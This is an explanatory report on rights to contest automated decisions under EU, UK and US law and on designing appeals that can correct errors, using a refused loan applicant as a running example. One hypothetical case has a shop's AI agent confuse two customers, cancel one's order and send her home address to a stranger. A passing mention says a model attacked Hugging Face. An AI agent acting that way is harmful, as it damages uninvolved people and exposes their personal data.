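In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier for companies to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. A company could rely on this ground even if a human could have taken the same decision. The proposal is in the data half of the Commission's Digital Omnibus package, separate from the half that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

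The proposal would help the lender. At present the lender can't easily argue that it has to automate, because its officers could decide all 10,000 applications in 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each. Under the proposal, that wouldn't matter. A refused applicant could still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

Vorniceanu and Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, object that a company could then justify automated decisions simply by having designed its business around them. In a position paper, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups for which Domínguez de Olazábal works, warns that automated decisions could become the default in credit and employment, with human intervention as a formality. The first objection is persuasive because the company itself chooses how its service works. Whether EDRi's warning comes true depends on how strictly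 authorities enforce the safeguards, which they must also enforce under the present rule.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, soon moved away from the change. The first draft, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, deleted the Commission's plan to allow some fully automated decisions, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) also found that the change to Article 22 appeared to be gone.

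By June the Council's presidency had produced five compromise texts. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, would have amended 14 articles of the GDPR. Governments didn't adopt it that month. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time.

The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Three summaries describe the agreed changes to the GDPR in some detail, and none mentions a change to Article 22 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*; Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026; Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). The deletion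 made in February therefore probably survived, though the agreed text itself would be stronger evidence than an omission from summaries.

Parliament hasn't agreed a position yet. In June, two of its committees published a joint draft report, which MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes as largely keeping the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. The report may still change, as *Ranking*, by the privacy organisation noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027, and the two institutions can negotiate only after Parliament has agreed it. As of November 2026, the present Article 22 still applies.

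The package could also make it harder for people to see their data. The Commission proposed that companies could refuse or charge for some access requests, including those that don't relate exclusively to data protection. This could well affect the refused applicant if she is preparing a lawsuit against the lender. The Council's version is narrower. Lewis Silkin gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the company.

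*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* summarises a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the Commission's changes to four past workplace disputes. In one, six Uber drivers had used access requests to learn how the company's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec conclude that the changes would make it harder for workers to get such information. This is a prediction from an institute with a clear interest in workers' rights, but the worry is reasonable, because people can't contest errors they don't know about.

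### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. It applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so an applicant whose file an officer read carefully could use Article 86 even if Article 22 of the GDPR didn't help her.

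The article gives a right only to an explanation. It doesn't oblige the lender to correct the file or reconsider the loan, and it sets no deadline. Market surveillance authorities enforce the Act, and for banks that authority is usually the financial supervisor. The right doesn't cover AI systems that run critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. Tools for detecting financial fraud aren't high-risk under the entry on credit, so someone whose application was blocked by such a tool may have to rely on the GDPR.

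It isn't entirely clear whether the 2026 postponement affects this right. It delays until December 2027 both the duties for Annex III systems and the rules that classify them as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Read literally, the article already gives the refused applicant a right to an explanation.

The lender would reply that its model can't legally be a high-risk system until the classification rules apply. This seems the stronger argument, because without those rules nothing identifies which systems Article 86 covers. Until a court decides the point, the applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone. Even after December 2027, the exemption for older systems might protect the lender.

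### Complaints against online platforms

The Digital Services Act covers decisions by online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, to remove or hide content, restrict payments to a user, or suspend an account because of illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms. It applies whether a human or a machine made the decision. People who reported content can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

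Under Article 20, the platform must offer a free electronic complaints system for at least six months after the decision. It must handle complaints promptly and give reasons for the result. Qualified staff must supervise the process, so software alone can't reject a complaint. Article 20 is stronger than Article 22 in one respect, because complainants don't have to prove that the original decision was solely automated.

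Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. Users pay nothing or a small fee. The platform has to cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the body's decision, so a user may still have to go to court.

National regulators enforce these duties, together with the European Commission for the largest platforms. Companies with fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in turnover are generally exempt. The refused loan applicant can't use these articles, but a trader could if a large marketplace's agent suspended his account for allegedly selling counterfeits.

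### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. A company may now make most significant decisions automatically without first showing that this is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or agreed to by the person. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data.

In return, the company has to tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. These safeguards apply if there was no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, the company must consider how far it relied on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. "Meaningful" makes it clearer than "solely" does that a nominal reviewer is not enough, but what counts as meaningful is still open to argument.

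A company normally has one month to answer an access request. Since June 2026 it has also had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days. The UK's data protection regulator enforces the rules. A British applicant who wants a review has lost fairly little, but she can no longer object that the lender could have used loan officers instead.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026, applies from 1 January 2027. It replaces a broader AI law that the state passed in 2024 but never put into effect. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, in fields such as lending, employment, housing and insurance.

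The deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. After an adverse decision, it must explain its reasons within 30 days, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for human review. The deployer must also keep records for three years. The state's attorney general enforces the law, which gives no rights to people outside the covered fields.

Colorado's approach mostly avoids the dispute over "solely". If the model's estimate materially influenced the refusal, the applicant keeps her rights even though an officer signed the letter. The lender could still argue that the influence wasn't material, but that would be hard if the officer almost always agreed with the model.

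California's privacy regulator has also adopted rules on automated decisions. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. The rules don't apply if a human knows how to interpret the output, considers it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is probably the most practical definition of human involvement in any of these laws.

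The business must notify people beforehand. It must also let them opt out or, in many cases, can instead offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. It has 45 days, or 90 with an extension, to answer a request for an explanation. The privacy regulator and the state's attorney general both enforce the rules. The rules don't apply to smaller businesses or to personal information that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, already covers. They might therefore not cover a refused loan applicant's file, even though they list lending.

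### US federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' own AI. It applies to *high-impact* AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A model whose advice led an agency to stop someone's disability benefit would be a clear example.

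The memorandum requires agencies to give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet its minimum requirements or stop using any system that didn't meet them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, and national security systems are exempt. The memorandum sets no deadline for answering an individual appeal. It instructs agencies but doesn't by itself let anyone sue, so a person whose appeal an agency ignores has to rely on other law, such as the benefit programme's appeal rules.

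### The refused loan applicant

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries have to apply from 20 November 2026, may soon be the applicant's best source of rights. If a lender uses automated processing to assess her creditworthiness, she can ask for an explanation, give her own view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if the processing is only partly automated, so the lender can't avoid its duties by having an officer confirm the result. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000.

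She should first use the GDPR to request her data and their sources. The answer would show that the lender matched the court judgment to her by name alone. She can then demand a correction under Article 16 and ask the lender to review the loan decision. Her corrected estimate would be above the lender's threshold, but none of these laws gives her a right to the loan. If the lender reviewed the case properly and found another good reason to refuse, it would have met its obligations.

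In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires most lenders to notify an applicant of their decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If they refuse, they must give the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. From January 2027, an applicant in Colorado could also ask for human review.

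### Someone harmed by an agent's action

Suppose that, while handling one customer's complaint, the shop's agent confuses her with another customer who has the same surname. It cancels the second customer's order for a €900 refrigerator and sends her home address to the first. The second customer never dealt with the agent, and nobody made a formal decision about her.

She could argue that the cancellation was an automated decision, since the Court in SCHUFA gave that term a wide meaning. But losing one order is probably not serious enough for Article 22. Article 86 doesn't apply because the agent isn't a high-risk system, and the Colorado and California rules don't cover refrigerators. M-25-21 mentions actions as well as decisions, but it applies only to federal agencies.

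Older and more general rules are more useful to her. The shop still owes her a refrigerator or a refund under the contract. She can ask for her data, and if the disclosure of her address creates a high risk for her, the shop has to tell her about it. She can also claim compensation under the GDPR, but has to prove that the shop broke the rules and that this caused her damage. The tribunal in the Air Canada chatbot case also applied ordinary liability law.

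A person who has no contract with the shop, and whose data the shop doesn't hold, would be worse off. If the shop's agent damaged a stranger's website, the stranger would normally have to prove fault, and the shop would hold the logs. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software released after 9 December 2026, makes it easier to obtain evidence from a manufacturer. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. It would help the stranger only if he found out that an agent had caused the damage. The AI Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system doesn't apply to someone who never interacted with it.

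| Law | Trigger | What the person can get | Deadline | Enforcer | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with serious effects | Explanation, human intervention, challenge | 1 month, or 3 if complex | Data protection authorities, courts | Minor effects; real human involvement |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Harmful decision based on an Annex III system | Explanation | None; right probably starts December 2027 | Market surveillance authorities | Critical infrastructure; some older systems |
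| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | Platform restricts content or an account, or rejects a report | Supervised complaint, outside review | Complaint within at least 6 months; outside ruling in 90–180 days | National regulators, European Commission | Small platforms; decisions such as loans |
| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention, challenge | 1 month for data access | Data protection regulator | Minor effects; real human involvement |
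| Colorado SB 26-189 | Tool materially influences an important decision | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | 30 days for the explanation | Attorney general | Decisions outside the covered fields |
| California privacy rules | Technology replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Notice, explanation, opt-out or human appeal | 45–90 days for the explanation | Privacy regulator, attorney general | Small businesses; much financial data |
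| M-25-21 | Federal agency uses high-impact AI | Human review and appeal where appropriate | None for individual appeals | The agencies and the White House budget office | Companies; national security systems |

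## Running an appeal that can change a decision

The applicant whose file contains someone else's court judgment can ask the lender to review her case. But if the clerk who reviews it sees the same judgment and the same estimate of 0.86, he will probably refuse her again in good faith. To give her a real chance, the lender has to make sensible choices at eight steps.

| Step | A good choice for the lender | Sign that the step is failing |
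|---|---|---|
| Notice | Explain in the refusal letter that a model was involved and how to appeal | Refused applicants in a telephone survey don't know they can appeal |
| Reasons | Name the recorded facts that lowered the estimate | People appeal about facts the model didn't use |
| Record | Send the data and their sources with the refusal | Only people who separately request their file ever find wrong data |
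| Filing | Use a short form and ask for proof later | Many people start the form and give up |
| Suspension | Keep the loan offer open during the appeal | Successful applicants find that the offer has expired |
| Review | Use a new reviewer who decides before seeing the score | Reviewers confirm refusals that contain planted errors |
| Decision | Answer each of the applicant's points in writing | Different appeals receive identical letters |
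| Remedy | Grant the loan, correct the file and repay her costs | The lender refuses the same person again for the same reason |

### Notice, reasons and the record

Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), objects that a right to human review leaves people to seek it after the harm has happened, which many lack the means or knowledge to do. An appeal link in the refusal letter is easy to add and helps with the second problem. It may also bring more appeals, and if they tripled to 600 a year, the reviews would take 150 hours instead of 50.

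The lender could prevent some of these appeals by showing applicants their data before it decides. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, by Huang and Grote, recommends this as the easiest way to catch wrong or outdated entries. The applicant would see "court judgment: yes" on the screen and object immediately.

*Two Means to an End Goal*, which draws on interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation and design, distinguishes between descriptive and normative explanations. A descriptive explanation of the refusal would be that the court judgment lowered her estimate to 0.86. A normative one would give the lender's reasons for counting court judgments and for requiring 0.90. She needs the descriptive explanation to find a mistake in her file, and the normative one to argue that the rule is unreasonable.

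The experts also described cases in which neither explanations nor appeals would help much, such as a system designed to punish people or one that mainly selects vulnerable people for checks. A successful appeal changes the decision about one person but leaves the system in use. The experts thought collective challenges, such as class actions, would work better in these cases.

### What "€300 more income" tells her

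A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the data that would have reversed the decision. Suppose the applicant earns €2,400 a month. For people like her, each extra €100 of income raises the model's estimate by 0.015, and removing the court judgment raises it by 0.08.

| Change to the data | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | Refused |
| €300 more income a month | 0.905 | Granted |
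| No court judgment | 0.94 | Granted |

Both counterfactuals are true, but the lender's letter will probably contain only one. Software that generates these explanations usually looks for the smallest change that reverses the result, so someone has to define "smallest". If €1,000 of income counts as one unit and a change from "yes" to "no" also counts as one, the extra income is a change of 0.3 and the missing judgment is a change of 1, so the software will choose the income.

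This explanation helps her with a future application. She can work more hours, apply again with €2,700 a month and get the loan. But she would be earning an extra €3,600 a year to make up for a mistake she didn't know about, and the judgment would still be in her file.

Huang and Grote trace the problem to the difference between recourse and contestation. Advice for recourse covers things an applicant can change, but a challenge often depends on things she can't change, such as her ethnicity, or on mistakes in the record. The lender also has a reason to withhold information that would support a challenge, because disclosing it could lead to complaints and liability. If several explanations are true, the lender may choose the one least likely to have those consequences.

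A counterfactual can still expose an error if it involves the wrong entry. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant's debts are too high for her income. If the bank tells her what debt-to-income ratio it would have accepted, she can work out that hers is already lower. The lender should always include the value it recorded. If it recorded an income of €2,400 as €2,100, "with €300 more" would hide the mistake, but "we recorded €2,100 and would have needed €2,400" would reveal it.

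Discrimination is harder to find this way. A company might reject a woman of colour who would have got an interview if she were a white man, but would still have been rejected if only her race or only her sex had been different. To rule out this kind of discrimination, she would have to test every combination of changes to her protected characteristics. If each characteristic has one alternative, that means seven tests for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

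Huang and Grote suggest letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. The lender would have to limit the number of questions, because someone with enough answers could copy the model or infer private information from it. Case workers also cost money, and Huang and Grote don't settle how much it is reasonable to spend on them. For the applicant with the false judgment, a copy of her file would be cheaper and more useful than ten questions.

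### Enough to start a review, and enough to win

Evidence can be strong enough to justify a review without being strong enough to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote call the first level a triggering standard and the second an overturn standard. To meet the triggering standard, a person has to show a serious possibility of error.

The applicant could meet the requirement for opening a review by writing that nobody has ever taken her to court and giving her date of birth. Before reversing the refusal, the lender should confirm in the court register that the judgment belongs to someone with a different date of birth, then run the model again without it. The lender can do this more easily than she can. If it demanded the register entry before opening a review, she would have to obtain a stranger's court record. But people with real judgments against them would deny them if the lender reversed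 every refusal on the applicant's word alone.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods don't provide enough to reverse a decision by the lender's own standards, even when an explanation looks absurd. They trained a model on a public set of 1,000 German credit records and found that it refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 in credit but would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382. Asking for more money should hardly make her more creditworthy, so the model seems to have made a mistake. But the mistake may be the hypothetical approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal at 1,344 was right.

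The proof uses a toy example in which an applicant has a single feature, x, and repays with probability x. The lender should approve anyone above 0.5, but its model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5. An applicant with x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, so the lender correctly refuses her. A similar applicant with x = 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52, so the lender wrongly approves the loan. The first applicant can truthfully say that the lender would approve someone almost identical to her, but it should have refused them both.

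An oddity like this still seems enough reason to start a review. Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for reversing a decision: wrong data, new facts and disagreement between equally good models. Wrong data are the clearest of these. If the lender's own model would approve the loan with the corrected data, the lender can defend its refusal only by doubting the model.

New facts, such as a contract for a better job, need more judgement. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that an ideal lender makes no more wrong decisions on average if it uses additional evidence. With a threshold of 0.90, however, additional evidence can increase the number of mistakes, though not their average cost. Suppose the lender approves 200 people, of whom 189 would repay. New evidence divides them into 100 who are certain to repay and 100 with an 89% chance. The lender would refuse the second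 group because it loses an average of €15 on each such loan. This would save money, but instead of wrongly approving 11 people, the lender would wrongly refuse 89.

An appeal avoids this result because the lender uses the new evidence only to reconsider people it has already refused. But applicants will send only evidence that favours them, so a reviewer should phone the new employer before relying on the contract.

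### When equally good models disagree

A lender that retrains its model on slightly different data may get the same overall accuracy but different estimates for individuals. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, trained two models to predict admission to a selective US university, one on a single year of applications and the other on that year and the year before. The models had similar accuracy, but when the researchers sorted the 19,545 applicants into ten score bands, 73.2% fell into different bands under the two models.

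Only some of these differences would change a decision. Suppose the lender trains 20 equally good models, and 13 would refuse a certain applicant while seven would accept her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if her data are correct, a model chosen at random from such a set has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her. The 13 that refuse her (65%) are wrong if she should get the loan, and the seven that accept her (35%) are wrong if she shouldn't, so the chance is at least the smaller of the two shares.

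The lender can't defend the refusal just by pointing to its model's accuracy, because seven equally accurate models would have accepted her. This doesn't mean that her refusal has a 35% chance of being wrong, since the proof concerns how the lender produces models, not how likely she is to deserve the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues treat disagreement between models as grounds for reversal, but a full review seems more sensible when most of the models would still refuse.

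The lender should choose the 20 models at random before it looks at her case. Otherwise it could keep training models until it had a set that agreed with its decision. Training and checking 20 models costs more than training and checking one, but the lender needs to do it only once for each new version and can then use the same set for every appeal.

### While the appeal is pending

A lender usually can't suspend a loan refusal during an appeal, because that would mean paying out the money. But it can keep the offered interest rate open. Suspension matters more when a decision takes away something the person already has.

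Suppose the lender's model cancels an existing customer's overdraft. If the cancellation is wrong, a two-week wait for the appeal costs her €400 in missed payments and fees. If it is right, leaving the overdraft open for those two weeks costs the lender an average of €100. If the appeal has a 30% chance of succeeding, waiting costs the customer an expected €120, while suspending the cancellation costs the lender an expected €70. The lender should leave the overdraft open, especially as the customer can less easily afford the loss. It could make an exception for suspected fraud, where two weeks might be enough to empty the account.

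### How reviewers respond to a score

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that such oversight mostly doesn't provide the intended protection. People tend to accept a system's advice when it is wrong and override it when it is right. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces this deference but doesn't remove it.

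Some policies require "meaningful" oversight, but Green finds little evidence that this solves the problem. Judges can already overrule the system, and they often do so to detain people it recommended releasing. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more.

Green also argues that human oversight helps organisations avoid blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

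Laboratory experiments show a smaller influence. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, participants in one experiment changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen (2019), participants who saw the algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), however, reports that the advice didn't improve their accuracy. The first account is probably right, because Green also acknowledges in a later summary that such advice can improve predictions.

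The admissions study by Lee and colleagues is the best recent evidence that experts can resist being swayed by a score. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which of two models' scores the admissions officer would see. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

That result is only partly reassuring for an individual applicant. The 95% interval runs from −0.23 to 1.07 percentage points, and only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an effect at the top of the range would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university used the score only to help them set priorities.

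Other field studies that Lee and colleagues summarise found both good and bad effects of human discretion. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used an algorithm to help decide which reports to investigate. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children, but the workers reduced it to 9% by using their own judgement. In Kentucky, judges overrode a recommended bail default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. *Man and machine* describes a study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm, apparently by using facts that it didn't have.

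None of these studies tested appeals. A reviewer at the lender also knows that her employer has already refused the applicant, which may make her more reluctant to disagree. But unlike the people in Green's examples, she has an applicant who tells her where to look. Checking whether two people have the same date of birth is much easier than judging whether 0.86 is a good estimate. Green's criticism is therefore most persuasive when the reviewer has only the original file.

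*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that much of the debate concerns whether the official exercises sound judgement, but the person affected also needs room to understand and question the decision. A careful reviewer who never hears from the applicant could still miss a false judgement.

### A review that can reach a different result

The reviewer needs the authority to reverse the refusal herself. If she must ask a manager before every reversal but can confirm a refusal alone, she has an obvious reason to confirm. She also needs enough time and must be able to accept new evidence. The lender could then use this procedure:

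1. A reviewer who had no part in the refusal checks the disputed data and receives the corrected file and the new evidence, but not the score.
2. She writes down whether she would grant the loan, and why.
3. The software runs the model on the corrected data and shows her the new estimate, preferably as a range.
4. She makes the final decision and gives a reason, whether or not she agrees with the model.
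5. A colleague checks a random sample of the cases in which she agreed.

Green thinks it is promising to have reviewers make a first judgement without the algorithm's advice, though he doubts that better procedures can remove the problem completely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends this, along with ranges, a manageable workload, checks on agreements and written reasons for agreeing. The written reasons matter because a reviewer who has to explain only her disagreements can save time by agreeing.

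The reviewer will usually know that the lender refused the loan, since few people appeal against an approval. The lender could mix in some approved applicants' files and hold back the appeal letters until the reviewer has made a first judgement. It would have to summarise the new evidence neutrally, which takes extra work, so it may want to do this only for a sample.

The lender can also test its reviewers. It might plant 20 invented appeals with clear errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. Or it could copy Lee and colleagues' design and show reviewers the score from one of two equally good models, chosen at random. The second test would need many cases. Even if the two models' scores differed in all 200 of a year's appeals, the lender could measure the effect on reversals only to within about 13 percentage points.

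### The decision and the remedy

The reviewer finds that the judgment belongs to someone else, and the new estimate is 0.94. Her letter to the applicant should say what was wrong, what the lender has corrected and what happens next. If she had confirmed the refusal, the letter would need to explain why the applicant's evidence didn't change the result, so that the applicant could decide whether to go to an ombudsman or a court.

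The lender should offer the loan on the original terms. If the applicant borrowed €5,000 elsewhere at 12% a year instead of 8% while she waited three months, she paid about €50 in extra interest, which the lender should repay. The lender should also correct her file at its source, because otherwise the next automatic update may put the judgment back. It should tell anyone to whom it passed the false information about the correction.

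Abiri would add published deadlines, reviewer access to the record, and remedies that correct the rules as well as the individual result. In this case, the rule to correct is the one that let the lender match court judgments by name alone.

### Feeling fairly treated and getting the right result

Several researchers have asked how to design systems that people can challenge. Almada (2019) argued that developers should plan for challenges from the beginning. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) studied responses to Australia's proposed AI ethics framework and found that respondents broadly saw contestability as a way to protect individuals but disagreed about what it requires. Alfrink and colleagues (2023) combined earlier proposals into a framework that covers both system features and development practices. These papers help with design, but they don't measure whether appeals correct mistakes.

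Experiments have mostly measured how people feel about appeals. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) compared several ways of appealing social media moderation decisions with having no appeal. None of the forms of appeal made the decisions seem fairer or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control. Participants also objected to the purpose of the moderation and to automation itself, which an appeal about one post can't change.

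Yurrita and colleagues (2023) got a more positive result in a study where 267 participants considered an imagined loan application. The chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) also warns that the mere presence of human oversight may not be enough. Perhaps people care more about being able to object than about knowing that an employee is involved.

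A procedure can also seem legitimate without being just. Abiri cites research in China in which the outward forms of law made even online censorship seem more legitimate, even though rights were not guaranteed and courts were not independent. A lender could send polite letters and meet every deadline without correcting any wrong refusals. Or it could correct many mistakes and still annoy people with a confusing form.

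The lender should therefore measure the two things separately. It can ask applicants whether they understood the process and had a chance to make their case, and report the answers by outcome, since people who got the loan will probably be happier with the procedure. To find out whether the results were right, it needs independent reviewers to decide a sample of the same cases again.

### Appeals against an agent's actions

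When the shop's agent cancelled a refrigerator order by mistake, the customer at least knew which shop to contact. An outsider may know only that some automated system sent him a message or changed his website, so he first has to find out who runs it.

The deployer can make this easy by including its name, a contact address and a case number in every message the agent sends. If the agent acts without sending a message, the outsider may have to start with an account name, a payment reference or a server address. The hosting company or model provider can then forward the complaint to its customer, without necessarily revealing who the customer is. This works only if the company's records connect the action to an account. Even Hugging Face couldn't tell from its own records whose model had attacked it, so a private individual would often have little chance without help.

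The next question is what the deployer can still undo.

| The agent's action | Remedy afterwards | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels an order | Restore it if the product is still available | Keep the product reserved for 48 hours |
| Deletes a warranty record | Restore it from a backup | Keep backups for longer than customers usually take to complain |
| Pays the wrong person | Ask for the money back, perhaps without success | Delay unusual payments for a day |
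| Sends a customer's address to a stranger | Warn the customer and ask the stranger to delete it | Stop the message before it goes out |

A delay gives the person a short time to appeal before the action takes effect, but only if they hear about it in time. The shop could tell the customer that it will cancel her order in 48 hours unless she objects. Someone who really wanted to cancel would lose little by waiting. No appeal can restore her privacy once the shop has disclosed her address, so the shop has to rely on checking the message before giving the address out.

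Undoing one action may also leave its consequences in place. After cancelling the order, the agent might have refunded the money, released the delivery slot and offered the refrigerator to someone else. An employee who only changes the order back to "active" would leave the customer waiting for a delivery that nobody has scheduled. He should follow the trace from the cancellation onwards, reverse what he can and tell the customer what he can't reverse.

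## Using appeals to find and correct errors

The applicant with the false court judgment now has her loan, and the lender has corrected her file. But the lender may have refused other people because of the same mistake, and most of them probably didn't appeal. The lender can use successful appeals to help find these people, but it can't tell from appeals alone how many refusals were wrong.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

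The lender reversed 60 of 200 appealed refusals, an overturn rate of 30%. Suppose its reviewers then start making a first judgement without seeing the score. Over the next two and a half years, the lender refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them appeal, and the reviewers reverse 300 refusals. The model is the same, but the overturn rate has doubled to 60% because the reviewers have become better at finding mistakes.

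Neither figure is the share of all refusals that were wrong, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. If the reviewers judged all 500 appeals correctly, 300 of the appealed refusals were wrong. Anywhere from none to all of the other 9,500 could also have been wrong, so the total number of wrong refusals lies between 300 and 9,800, or 3% to 98% of all refusals.

This range narrows if we assume that people who were wrongly refused are at least as likely to appeal as people who were correctly refused. In that case, neither the error rate among people who didn't appeal nor the overall error rate can be higher than 60%. The assumption is plausible, but it would be false if the lender's mistakes mainly affected people who don't know they can appeal.

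### Re-reviewing a random sample

A better way to narrow the range is to review some of the refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose the lender picks 400 of the 9,500 at random, and its reviewers find that 32 (8%) were wrong. The estimated total is then

300 + 9,500 × 32/400 = 1,060,

or 10.6% of the 10,000 refusals. The 95% interval runs from about 8.5% to 13.5%. At 15 minutes per case, the re-review takes 100 hours. It suggests that appeals uncovered only 300 of about 1,060 wrong refusals, or 28%.

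The calculation assumes that the reviewers judge correctly. If they notice only half of the wrong refusals in the sample, the true rate among the unappealed cases is 16% instead of 8%. If they catch every wrong refusal but also reverse 5% of the correct ones, the true rate is about 3%. The lender can roughly estimate both error rates by adding invented cases with known answers to the sample.

The reviewers also have less information than in an appeal, because no applicant has told them about a new job or pointed out a wrong entry. The lender could ask 50 of the 400 people to check their own files for anything the reviewers missed. Even a perfect re-review would find only refusals that were wrong by the lender's own standards. It wouldn't show who would have repaid, because the lender has no repayment data for these people.

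### Appeals against health insurers

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US government's health insurance, which mainly covers people over 65. The insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning that they must approve a treatment in advance. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), they fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

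If every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the share of wrong denials is between 9% and 98%, by the same arithmetic as for the lender. Even the lower figure is uncertain because, as KFF points out, some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary documents. These figures also don't measure the accuracy of AI. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the data don't separate the denials made by AI from the rest.

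KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a 2025 overturn rate of 67% for Medicare Advantage. The fall from 80.7% may not be real, since the newer figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests. The 2025 rate was 47% for managed care under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% for plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace.

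The programmes may differ partly because, of the three, only Medicare Advantage automatically sends a case to an independent reviewer when an insurer upholds its own denial. This gives the insurer a reason to review appeals carefully. A high overturn rate could therefore be a sign of careful reviews as well as of poor initial decisions. The new rules also don't require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so a reported rate of 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

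The US health department's inspectors carried out a random re-review much like the lender's. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022), they sampled 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some. The inspectors estimated that 13% of the denials met Medicare's coverage rules and so should probably have been approved. In an earlier study, they found that insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed in 2014–2016. The periods differ, and the 75% includes claims for payment, but the two figures are too far apart to use one to estimate the other.

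In 2018 the insurers denied 1.5 million requests and reversed 86,193 of those denials on appeal. If 13% of that year's denials were wrong, that is 195,000 denials, and appeals left at least 109,000 of them in place. Insurers also found some of their mistakes without an appeal.

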